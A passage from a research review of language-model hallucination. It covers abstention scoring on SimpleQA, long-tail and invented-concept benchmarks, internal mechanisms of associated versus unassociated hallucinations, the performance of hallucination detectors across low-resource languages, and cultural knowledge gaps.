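| 0% | 0 | 46 | 40 |
| 50% | 1 | −8 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | −116 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | −440 | 40 |

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. When the questions did not mention scoring, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with one point deducted for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which means that its wrong answers fell from 44% of all questions to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers.

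When the instructions did state the scoring rule, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. For the test with no penalty, the researchers changed the method so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. There was therefore no longer a trade-off between accuracy and caution.

Stating the rule did not make the models' confidence estimates reliable, though. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the double-answer method all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. This is a serious limitation for cultural questions, because a model with 95% confidence in a mistaken naming custom will answer at any of these thresholds. The rule gives developers a reason to improve a model's confidence estimates, but does not itself improve them.

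The experiment shows that scoring can change which method looks better, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from developers pursuing high test scores. That pursuit is a plausible cause, since companies advertise their scores, but other causes also remain after post-training. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which training a finished model on new facts at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them, so adding a few thousand local facts at this stage may not be a safe fix. Users also rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that has learned to follow one still needs a sensible default.

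### Accuracy on rare facts

In the theorem, a model can remember a fact after seeing it once, but real models often need many more repetitions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question. For the question of where Dante was born, these were the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, was 25% on questions with 10 relevant documents and above 55% on questions with 10,000.

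The counts of matching documents are rough. When the researchers checked 300 of these documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. If a fact had ten matching documents, perhaps only three or four stated it.

People given the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. To test whether the documents mattered, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time after removing every matching document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents and barely changed on those that had lost few, which the model had already answered badly. This is good evidence that seeing relevant documents in training causes much of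 the model's accuracy.

The study also found that more text of the same kind would not help much, because five independently gathered English training collections covered largely the same facts. The rank correlations between their document counts were 0.87 to 0.97. Accuracy improved only slowly with model size. Extending the trend for BLOOM, the study estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights to answer rare questions well. That forecast assumes the training methods of 2022 and is a poor guide to current models. The study also covered only English, and it measured accuracy without separating hallucinations from abstentions.

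*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2023) introduced PopQA, a set of questions chosen by the page views of Wikipedia articles. According to *CoLoTa* (2025), a later set of questions about obscure subjects, that work showed that models memorise long-tail facts less well. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 were less accurate on moderately popular subjects than on popular ones, and less accurate still on rare ones. Even for the most popular group, GPT-4 answered only 48% of general questions correctly. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes cultural knowledge among the long-tail failures that persist as models grow, and describes these failures as poorly understood.

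### Asking about things that do not exist

Accuracy studies don't show whether a model that lacks a fact will abstain. *PhantomBench* tests this by asking models about 62,411 invented concepts. Haeji Jung and Hila Gonen made these by cutting up real terms and names and recombining the parts into new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any that appeared in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, which removed 28% of the candidates. Another model then judged whether the tested model had abstained in each reply. The hallucination rate is the share of all replies in which it had not.

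Six small models answered questions about the whole set. Their rates of guessing ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, a wide range for models of similar size. The researchers tested 17 more models on parts of the set. The table gives some of the results for 1,060 invented medical, scientific and legal terms. Most model names are followed by the model's size in billions of weights.

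| Model | Hallucination rate when asked if the term exists | When asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

The larger Qwen and Llama models in the table guessed more about meanings than the smaller ones. Extra training in a subject had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, hallucinated in 47% of replies, compared with 90% for the general model. BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral, hallucinated in 76%, compared with 67% for general Mistral. On invented legal terms, a legal version of Mistral hallucinated in 90%, compared with 64% for the general model. By analogy, training a model on more Arabic or Igbo text would not necessarily teach it the limits of its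 knowledge of those cultures.

Jung and Gonen then compared the invented concepts with real ones. They called a concept rare if it had no more than 15 matches in Dolma and common if it had at least 500. They measured how often eight models abstained on four types of question about terms and names, which gave 64 comparisons. Abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those on rare concepts, but only 0.31 with those on common ones. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rates rose and fell together in exact proportion.)

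The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for example by admitting ignorance or suggesting that the user had misspelled something. About 9% of the typical model's abstentions on rare concepts would have had to be of a different type to match the mix for invented ones, compared with over 40% to match the mix for common ones.

These results suggest that models often treat a rare concept much like one that doesn't exist. They don't show that answers about rare concepts are equally false, because a description of a rare festival may be correct, while any description of an invented one is a hallucination. The concepts came from English sources, so applying the results to proverbs or rituals in a small language is an inference, though a reasonable one because most of them rarely appear in text.

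An abstention can still include false information. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies that the judge had counted as abstentions and found hallucinations about related subjects in 11 of them. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Mistral replied that it was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport and gave a date for it. The researchers marked the collision as a hallucination.

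## How a wrong answer forms inside the model and when it can be detected

A model may compute a recalled fact differently from a guess, even though the two can look the same to a reader. Researchers have built detectors that use such differences to flag hallucinations. The detectors work fairly well when the model has learned almost nothing about its subject, and much worse when it has learned a strong but misleading association.

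### How a model recalls a fact

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a small model that researchers often study because its weights are public, has 32. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. A mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each hidden state. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's hidden state to predict the next token.

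*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) follows a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues in describing recall as three steps. Its example is the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of".

1. In the early layers, the model builds up a representation of the subject. The hidden states at "Barack Obama" come to hold things the model has learned about him.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information forward to the last token, "of".
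3. The later layers read off the detail that the prompt asks for, and the model predicts "Honolulu".

The evidence for these steps comes from experiments in which researchers corrupt a hidden state or block attention at a particular layer, then measure how much the prediction changes.

A model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston can still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with a plausible city, such as Portland. Cheang and colleagues call this an unassociated hallucination. In what they call an associated hallucination, the model draws on a link it has learned between the subject and the wrong answer. For example, it might say that Obama was born in Chicago, because he worked there and the two names often appear together.

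### Telling the two apart by blocking attention

To see how common each kind is, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 prompts asking for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they ran the prompt again but blocked attention from the person's name, so the last token could no longer take in information about that person. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, whose average is M, it is

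JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose a model gives one name a probability of 90% and another 10%. If blocking attention changes these to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.01, so the person's name hardly mattered. If blocking reverses them to 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 0.53.

A wrong answer counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 7,381 unassociated hallucinations and 1,406 associated ones. The associated hallucinations made up 16% of all wrong answers.

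This threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Many correct answers must fall below their own average, so some "unassociated" hallucinations may still draw on something the model learned about the person. The test also labels a hallucination as associated when it depends on the name as much as correct answers do, so some of the similarity between associated hallucinations and correct answers is built into the labels. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their results on attention, but they found the same pattern when they corrupted hidden states, which they had not used for labelling.

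They also compared the last token's hidden state across different prompts. By layer 25, the average similarity was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, and about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. A similarity of 1 means the states point in the same direction. When little information about the person reaches the last token, its hidden states probably stay alike because the prompts share the same wording.

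The balance between the two kinds depends on how well known the person is. Cheang and colleagues divided people into three groups by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. The table shows the most viewed and least viewed groups.

| People asked about | Correct answers | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| Most popular | 52% | 34% | 14% |

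Studies of long-tail facts had already shown that models make more mistakes about rare subjects. The new finding is that the kind of mistake also changes with the subject's popularity. Associated hallucinations were about 1% of the wrong answers about the least popular people and 29% of those about the most popular.

### Which hallucinations detectors catch

There are two main ways to detect a hallucination as a model produces it. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden states. This requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals. The other is to sample repeatedly, asking the same question several times with some randomness and treating disagreement between the answers as a warning. The simplest version is the double-answer method that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA.

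Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| What the detector uses | AUROC for unassociated hallucinations | AUROC for associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
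| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Repeated sampling shows most clearly why the results differ. When a model knows little about a person, it spreads its probability over many names, and the sampled answers disagree. A strong association concentrates the probability on a few answers, so the model tends to repeat the same mistake. A second model, Mistral 7B, gave similar results.

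A detector based only on popularity, measured by page views, did nearly as well as the probes on unassociated hallucinations, without using the answer at all. This suggests that the probes may partly be detecting that a person is obscure. That would be much less useful for local culture, where nearly every subject is obscure and a detector has to separate right answers from wrong ones within that group. The AUROC figures do not measure this, since the correct answers used for comparison were mostly about better-known people.

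Cheang and colleagues then trained models to refuse questions they would get wrong. They did this twice, with different training examples:

- A model trained to refuse on unassociated hallucinations refused 82% of new cases of that kind. It also refused 28% of the questions that produce associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly.
- A model trained to refuse on associated hallucinations refused only 33% of new cases of that kind, and 23.5% of the unassociated ones.

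The first model refused associated hallucinations about as often as correct answers, so it had hardly learned to distinguish them.

Even at 82%, a user would get mostly false answers about obscure people. If the first model's refusal rates were the same at every level of popularity, it would answer about 212 of 1,000 questions about the least popular people, and 176 of those answers (83%) would be wrong. It would answer about 529 of 1,000 questions about the most popular people and get 162 (31%) wrong, and most of those errors would be associated hallucinations.

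### Obscure subjects and borrowed customs

These results suggest that hallucinations about obscure local subjects may be comparatively easy to flag. If a model has learned almost nothing about a village festival, the date it invents will probably vary between samples. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment covered only people's relatives and birth dates.

Detection is likely to be harder when the model has learned a strong association that is wrong in context. For example, a model that has learned from Yoruba Bibles to identify Èṣù with the devil could produce that answer through the same internal process it uses to recall a true fact. Something similar may happen when a model applies a dominant culture's custom to a question about a local one, such as giving Haile Gebrselassie's daughter the second name Gebrselassie. That is an inference, since none of the studies discussed here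 tested a detector on this kind of error.

The nearest test is in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025). They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise, the attribute was random. Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but most, including probes and measures based on the model's probabilities, failed when it was 0.9. Training models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as ρ rose. Models with a billion weights had the same problem as those with 100 million.

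A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why confidence is a poor guide here. Suppose a pattern holds in 99% of cases, and each case scores +1 if it follows the pattern and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction for an unfamiliar case is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98. A detector that flags any prediction weaker than 0.8 will accept this one, even for the 1% of cases that are exceptions. If there is no pattern, the best prediction is 0, and the detector flags it. A naming custom that holds for most people in the training data but not for Ethiopians would produce exceptions of this kind.

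Wang and colleagues also tested existing models on SimpleQA, measuring how often the people, places and other things named in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. As this overlap increased, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often over ten attempts. This is weak evidence on its own, because answers with a high overlap may also be more likely to be true. The results for two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, are stronger evidence, because detectors became steadily worse at telling these models' right answers from their wrong ones as the overlap increased. Most detectors were barely better than chance where the overlap was greatest.

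Some evidence also suggests that dominant cultures intrude while a model computes an answer. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained decoders to turn a model's hidden states at each layer into English sentences. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, about popular snacks at shopping malls in South Korea. The decoded sentences mentioned Japan at layers 10 to 14 and Korea only from layer 18. The model then answered with hotteok, a Korean snack.

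Across many such questions, the right culture first appeared at layer 13 on average for China and the United States, at layer 18 for Ethiopia and Azerbaijan, and at layer 22 for Algeria. Before that, the decoded sentences often named a neighbouring country, a wider region or a default culture, which was Japan for Llama and the United States for Google's Gemma. This fits the idea that a model can answer from a better-known culture if the right one appears too late or not at all. But the decoders are also language models, so some of the references to Japan may come from them. Yu and colleagues did not test whether a detector could spot the resulting errors.

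A borrowed custom may not fit clearly into either of the two categories. For example, a model asked about Algerian weddings might describe a French custom. If it has effectively ignored the word "Algerian", blocking attention from that word will change little, and the test will class the answer as unassociated. But the model could still be confident and consistent, because it strongly associates weddings with the French custom. It is not yet known whether a detector would catch such an answer.

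Asking the model how sure it is does not seem to be a reliable alternative. On culturally unfamiliar questions in *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual set of short factual questions, most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. The benchmark measures such gaps by expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten groups by reported confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. A model that reported 95% confidence in every answer and got 40% right would have an error of 55 points. The error was 34 points for GPT-5.2, 39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68 for Qwen3-Next.

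### Detection across languages

Language models are wrong more often in low-resource languages, and hallucination detectors have to work despite this. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested how well they do, using thousands of simple questions about capitals, countries and official languages. They translated the questions from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu and put them to four Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The largest model correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German, but it answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali.

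Datta and colleagues compared probes with two methods that each sample 20 answers. SelfCheckGPT checks how closely the wording of the main answer matches the samples. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread, so it is zero if all 20 mean the same thing. The probes did better than both methods in every language.

The table shows approximate averages for the four models on the questions about capitals. The probes used the models' attention scores.

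| Language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, probe trained in the same language | AUROC, probe trained only in English | AUROC, probe trained in all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| German | 64% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Accuracy was almost two-thirds lower in Bengali than in English, but the AUROC of a probe trained in the same language as the questions was only about a tenth lower. The difference between the two drops was smaller on multiple-choice questions about science and the humanities, where accuracy was about a third lower in Bengali and the AUROC about a fifth lower.

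A probe trained only on English answers performed close to chance in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Training on all five languages largely solved the problem, but required labels in each language. For the capitals, that meant about 2,000 labelled answers per language, which would be a considerable effort for a small community.

Datta and colleagues suggest that detectors still perform well because their task is easier. A detector chooses between two labels, while a model has to choose each token from a large vocabulary that it knows less well in Bengali or Urdu. This is plausible, but their labelling probably exaggerates the contrast. They counted any answer that did not contain the reference answer as a hallucination, which would include abstentions and unexpected spellings. When they checked 50 answers about capitals in each language by hand, the labels were right for 90% in English but only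 80–82% in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Most of the mislabelled answers outside English were correct, so the models' true accuracy in those languages was probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

Even when a detector's AUROC is steady across languages, users can be exposed to more false answers in some languages than in others. Suppose a detector catches 75% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 30% of correct answers in both English and Bengali. With the accuracies in the table, about 10% of the answers it does not flag would be false in English, compared with 48% in Bengali.

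Transfer between languages is not always poor. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) used 772 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in English and in Arabic translation. They trained small classifiers on measurements of six models' hidden states, attention and probabilities. The table shows how well these classifiers detected hallucinations in Arabic.

| Model | AUROC in Arabic after training on Arabic | AUROC in Arabic after training on English |
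|---|---|---|
| Silma | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Allam | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Transfer between English and Arabic failed for Silma and Allam, the two models built mainly for Arabic, but did not reduce detection performance for Phi-4-mini. A detector trained on Arabic found a usable signal inside Silma, but the signal evidently took a different form in English. Alansari and colleagues rescaled the English and Arabic measurements separately before comparing them, which may partly explain why transfer worked better for some of their models than for those Datta and colleagues studied.

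Some of these scores, such as the 0.83 for Aya's detector in English, are surprisingly high for questions based on misconceptions, which a model could easily have learned as strong associations. Alansari and colleagues did not separate associated from unassociated hallucinations, so their results don't contradict those of Cheang and colleagues, but they are a reason not to assume that every confident falsehood is undetectable.

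They also tested detectors on *HalluScore*, the Arabic benchmark with questions on proverbs and local words. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing detection on local culture. Detectors trained and tested on it had AUROCs from 0.57 for Phi-4-mini to 0.80 for Aya. Both figures are very uncertain, because the published scores imply that Phi-4-mini answered only about 9 of the 206 test questions correctly and Aya about 12. When a model gets almost everything wrong, a detector has few correct answers to learn from.

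Translating the answers as well as the questions weakens the test. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) translates labelled English questions and answers into French, Bengali and Amharic and keeps the labels. This shows whether a probe can recognise the same true and false answers in another language, but not whether it would detect a mistake that a model makes only in that language, as Llama did with Albemarle in Hindi.

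### Judging finished statements

A model can also detect hallucinations by judging whether a statement is true. Ralethe and Buys (2026), in *Multi-Hall-SA*, tested this in English and four South African languages: isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. They took facts from the government's website and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet insert the same error into the English and the translated version. For example, it changed the department that issues identity documents from Home Affairs to Social Development. Other errors changed a date, a number or a place. Native speakers checked a sample. Four models with 8 to 12 billion weights then labelled 3,500 statements in each language, half of them false, as factual or hallucinated.

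Ralethe and Buys report that the models detected "up to 23.6% fewer hallucinations" in the South African languages. That figure is not a count of hallucinations. It is the relative fall in the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% in English to an average of 55% in the other four languages. The F1 score combines a detector's precision (P) with its recall (R), which here means the share of false statements that it flags:

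F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Because half of the statements were false, a program that flagged every statement would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 67%. Llama scored lower than that in all four South African languages. The best model, Gemma 3 12B, scored 86% in English and between 71% and 78% in the others. The models' average gap from English ranged from about 9 points for isiXhosa to 16 for Sepedi.

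In these languages, the models missed about 21% of the false statements they had caught in English, but wrongly flagged only about 5% of the true ones they had accepted. Gemma's score fell more for wrong names of people and organisations (from 84% to 68%) than for wrong numbers (from 89% to 83%).

Datta and colleagues found that detection is only slightly worse in low-resource languages. Ralethe and Buys seem to contradict this, but the two studies' designs are too different for a direct comparison.

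| | Datta and colleagues | Ralethe and Buys |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | The tested model's own wrong answers | Errors that another model inserted on purpose |
| Detector | A trained probe, or repeated sampling | A model's judgement of the text, without extra training |
| Languages besides English | German, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu | isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi, Sesotho |
| Main measure | AUROC | F1 score |

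The choice of measure could explain part of the disagreement. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks answers, while F1 also depends on how many it flags. If a model ranked Sepedi statements as well as English ones but flagged fewer of them as false, it would have a lower F1 score in Sepedi with the same AUROC. The lopsided errors in *Multi-Hall-SA* suggest that this kind of under-flagging contributed.

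The tasks also require different knowledge. Rejecting the statement about identity documents requires understanding the Sepedi sentence and knowing which department issues them. A probe requires neither, because it only checks for signs that the model answered with little relevant information. But it needs the model's hidden states from when the answer was generated. Someone checking an isiZulu leaflet that a chatbot has already written usually has only the text, so the weaker results of Ralethe and Buys are probably the better guide to how much an automatic check could help them.

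## The language of the question and the culture it asks about

When a model wrongly answers a question in Bengali about a Bengali custom, it may have a weak command of Bengali, or it may never have learned about the custom. To separate these causes, researchers have to vary the language of the question independently of its subject.

| | Widely documented subject | Local subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Question in English** | What is the capital of France? | What is a halkhata? |
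| **Question in Bengali** | ফ্রান্সের রাজধানী কী? | হালখাতা কী? |

The two questions in each column mean the same thing. A halkhata is the new account book that Bengali shopkeepers open at the start of the Bengali year. If a model gets the capital of France wrong only in Bengali, the likely cause is its weaker command of Bengali. If it misdescribes the halkhata in both languages, it probably lacks information about the custom. If it misdescribes the halkhata only in English, it may have that information but fail to connect it to the word in Latin letters. A wrong answer to the Bengali question about the halkhata isn't enough on its own to identify the cause.

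A model's cultural knowledge seems to be partly separate from its general command of language. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons (single numbers that a layer computes) that most influenced models' answers about everyday life in 16 countries. They left out those that mattered most in a reading test whose answer was always a country named in the passage, since such neurons may react only to country names. The neurons they kept made up less than 1% of the total. Suppressing them lowered scores on cultural tests by up to 30% but barely affected scores on most general tests of language understanding.

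### Missing knowledge

Shen and colleagues, whose FactNet links Wikidata statements to Wikipedia passages, used it to test two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B. They turned 2,000 facts into questions with English labels, such as "When was Albert Einstein born?" The models had no documents to consult. The facts came in three tiers, from the best-resourced languages to the least-resourced. The table gives wrong answers as a share of attempted answers and refusals as a share of all questions.

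| Tier | GPT-4o, wrong | GPT-4o, refused | Qwen, wrong | Qwen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4% | 2.1% | 27.8% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 35.7% | 2.8% | 39.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 44.1% | 3.5% | 48.3% | 3.2% |

GPT-4o's wrong answers rose from about 22% of all questions in the first tier to 43% in the third, while its refusals rose by only 1.4 points, or about 15 more wrong answers for each additional refusal. Because the questions were in English, weakness in other languages can explain little of this rise, except perhaps where a subject's name has no usual English form. The 44.1% is therefore not a hallucination rate for questions in low-resource languages.

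The contents of the tiers are less clear. FactNet sorts languages into tiers by the size of their Wikipedia editions: 71 languages with at least 100,000 articles, 94 with between 10,000 and 100,000, and 151 with fewer. But a fact can appear in editions from several tiers, as Einstein's birth date probably does in all three. The description of the test gives no rule for assigning a fact to a tier, and in one place it calls the first tier simply "English". The table measures obscurity fairly well if the third tier contains only subjects that no large edition covers. But if Shen and colleagues put a fact there because a small edition mentioned it, the tier could include many facts about famous people, and the effect of real obscurity would be larger than the table suggests.

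GPT-4o's error rates on the English facts were 34.2% for dates, 31.7% for relationships between people or organisations, 16.5% for measurements and 12.8% for locations. The sample had equal numbers of each type, so the average of these rates should equal the published total of 22.4%, but it is 23.8%. The four rates count refusals in the denominator, and excluding refusals raises the average to 24.4%. This discrepancy of one or two points is small compared with the difference of almost 22 points between tiers, but it is a reason not to trust the decimals.

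Many of the wrong answers came close to a true fact. Shen and colleagues classified 34% of them as confusion between related or similarly named subjects, 28% as swapped dates, such as a date of death given as a date of birth, and 24% as distorted values, such as a wrong number with the right unit. The remaining 14% included inventions with no clear source. None of the questions concerned customs, proverbs or beliefs, so the test shows how models handle obscure facts but provides little evidence about culture in particular.

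### Weak command of the query language

Studies disagree about whether a model answers cultural questions better in English or in the local language. Yamamoto and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ying and colleagues in which models did better when the language matched the culture. They also cite BLEnD, Myung and colleagues' 2024 test of everyday knowledge, in which matching the language did not always help for low-resource languages.

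Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, offer an explanation that fits both results. They gave models two sets of multiple-choice questions, one general and one about local culture, each in English and in a local language. The general questions need no local knowledge, so any difference in performance between the languages should come from how well a model handles each language. On the cultural questions, the difference also depends on which language gives the model better access to what it has learned.

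Suppose a model gets 80% of general questions right in English and 65% in Bengali. On questions about Bangladesh, it gets 60% right in English and 54% in Bengali. English leads by 15 points on the general questions but by only 6 on the local ones. If the model's weaker Bengali were the only factor, English should lead by about 15 points on both. The 9-point difference is an advantage Bengali gives in access to local knowledge. This advantage is easy to miss in the raw scores because English still scores higher on the local questions.

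Percentage points are convenient for an example but unreliable when one set of questions is harder than the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a difficulty, b, for each question and an ability, θ, for each model on each set of questions in each language:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

They assumed that a question is equally difficult in both languages, so any difference in results between the languages appears in θ. They then calculated three gaps:

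- general gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions
- local gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on local questions
- knowledge gap = local gap − general gap

A gap of −0.79 would reduce a 90% chance of a correct answer to 80%, but a 70% chance to 51%.

Across 13 languages and 79 models, the general gap averaged −0.79, and in the main results it was negative for every model in every language. The local gap was positive for some combinations of model and language and negative for others. The knowledge gap was positive for 98% of the combinations. The last two columns of the table convert the average gaps into chances of a correct answer, for a question that a model has a 60% chance of getting right in English.

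| Languages, from least to most resourced | General gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap | Chance in the local language, general question | Chance in the local language, local question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 | 31% | 53% |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 | 37% | 54% |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 | 41% | 58% |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 | 47% | 65% |

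Models had much more trouble with general questions in Telugu and Nepali than in French or Chinese, but the knowledge gap was no smaller. On this evidence, the models' weak command of Telugu explains much of their poor performance in it, so a low score on a cultural test in Telugu does not prove that they lack the knowledge.

Asking in the local language worked best when the model was strong or its developers came from the region. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most local questions better in the local language. Models built in China had an average local gap of +1.07 on Chinese questions, compared with +0.28 for other models. For Arabic, the two models from the United Arab Emirates averaged +0.82, while the others averaged −0.12.

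Zhang and colleagues also tested five models that developers had trained further for Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five answered local questions better in their own language than in English, but they still answered general questions better in English. For the Greek and Polish models, the knowledge gap was larger than the average for general-purpose models in the same language, but for the Persian and Arabic models it was slightly smaller. The extra training may have improved those models' Persian and Arabic without adding much knowledge.

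Translation could explain part of the knowledge gap. The general questions came from an English test that others had translated into the local languages, while the local questions came from regional tests that Zhang and colleagues translated into English using a model. If translation makes questions harder, it widens English's lead on the general questions and narrows it on the local ones. This would create a positive knowledge gap even if neither language gave better access to the model's knowledge. The gap averages about 0.75 across the 13 languages. A translation penalty of 0.38 in each direction, enough to lower the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 62%, would account for all of it.

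Native speakers rated the English translations, and the researchers kept only the good ones, so a large translation penalty seems unlikely. Such a penalty would also not explain why Chinese-built models had nearly twice the knowledge gap of other models on the same Chinese questions (1.44 against 0.74). But models may have seen some questions in their original language during training, which would also inflate the local language's advantage, and Chinese developers are probably more likely to have collected Chinese exam questions. The local language's advantage is probably real but smaller than the published figures.

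Some figures for single languages are also uncertain, because the study had only 73 local questions for Japan and 75 for Poland, compared with 1,000 for China. It left out models that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, so it does not cover those with the weakest command of these languages. The study did not measure hallucination, since the models only had to choose among given answers.

### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

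A model can interpret a question correctly and have learned the right answer for a culture, yet answer for a different culture. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the usual colour there.

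They then tested seven models on questions with two options, one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. The models usually scored more than 10 points higher on English questions that began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" than on the same questions in the local language without that sentence. The largest difference was 68 points, for the small model Aya 8B in Bengali.

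This comparison changes both the query language and the mention of the country, so the 68 points probably reflect weak Bengali as well as unused knowledge. In a further test, Veselovsky and colleagues put a single culturally specific word, such as the name of a local dish or currency, before the question, and the gap shrank greatly.

The gap also depends on what the questions are about. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the local option. Random guessing would choose it 50% of the time.

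| Questions | Country not named | Country named | Country not named, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city the user probably lives in | 43% | 100% | 67% |
| Which name the user probably has | 61% | 91% | 75% |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 56% | 79% | 64% |
| CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge | 75% | 86% | 77% |

The gap was largest for questions about the user's city and name, which have no definite answer unless the model knows where the user lives. A model that guesses an American city or name is assuming too much about the user, but it isn't making a false statement about Turkey. On CulturalBench, which is closer to a test of customs, naming the country added 11 points. The larger gaps therefore exaggerate how much knowledge of customs models leave unused.

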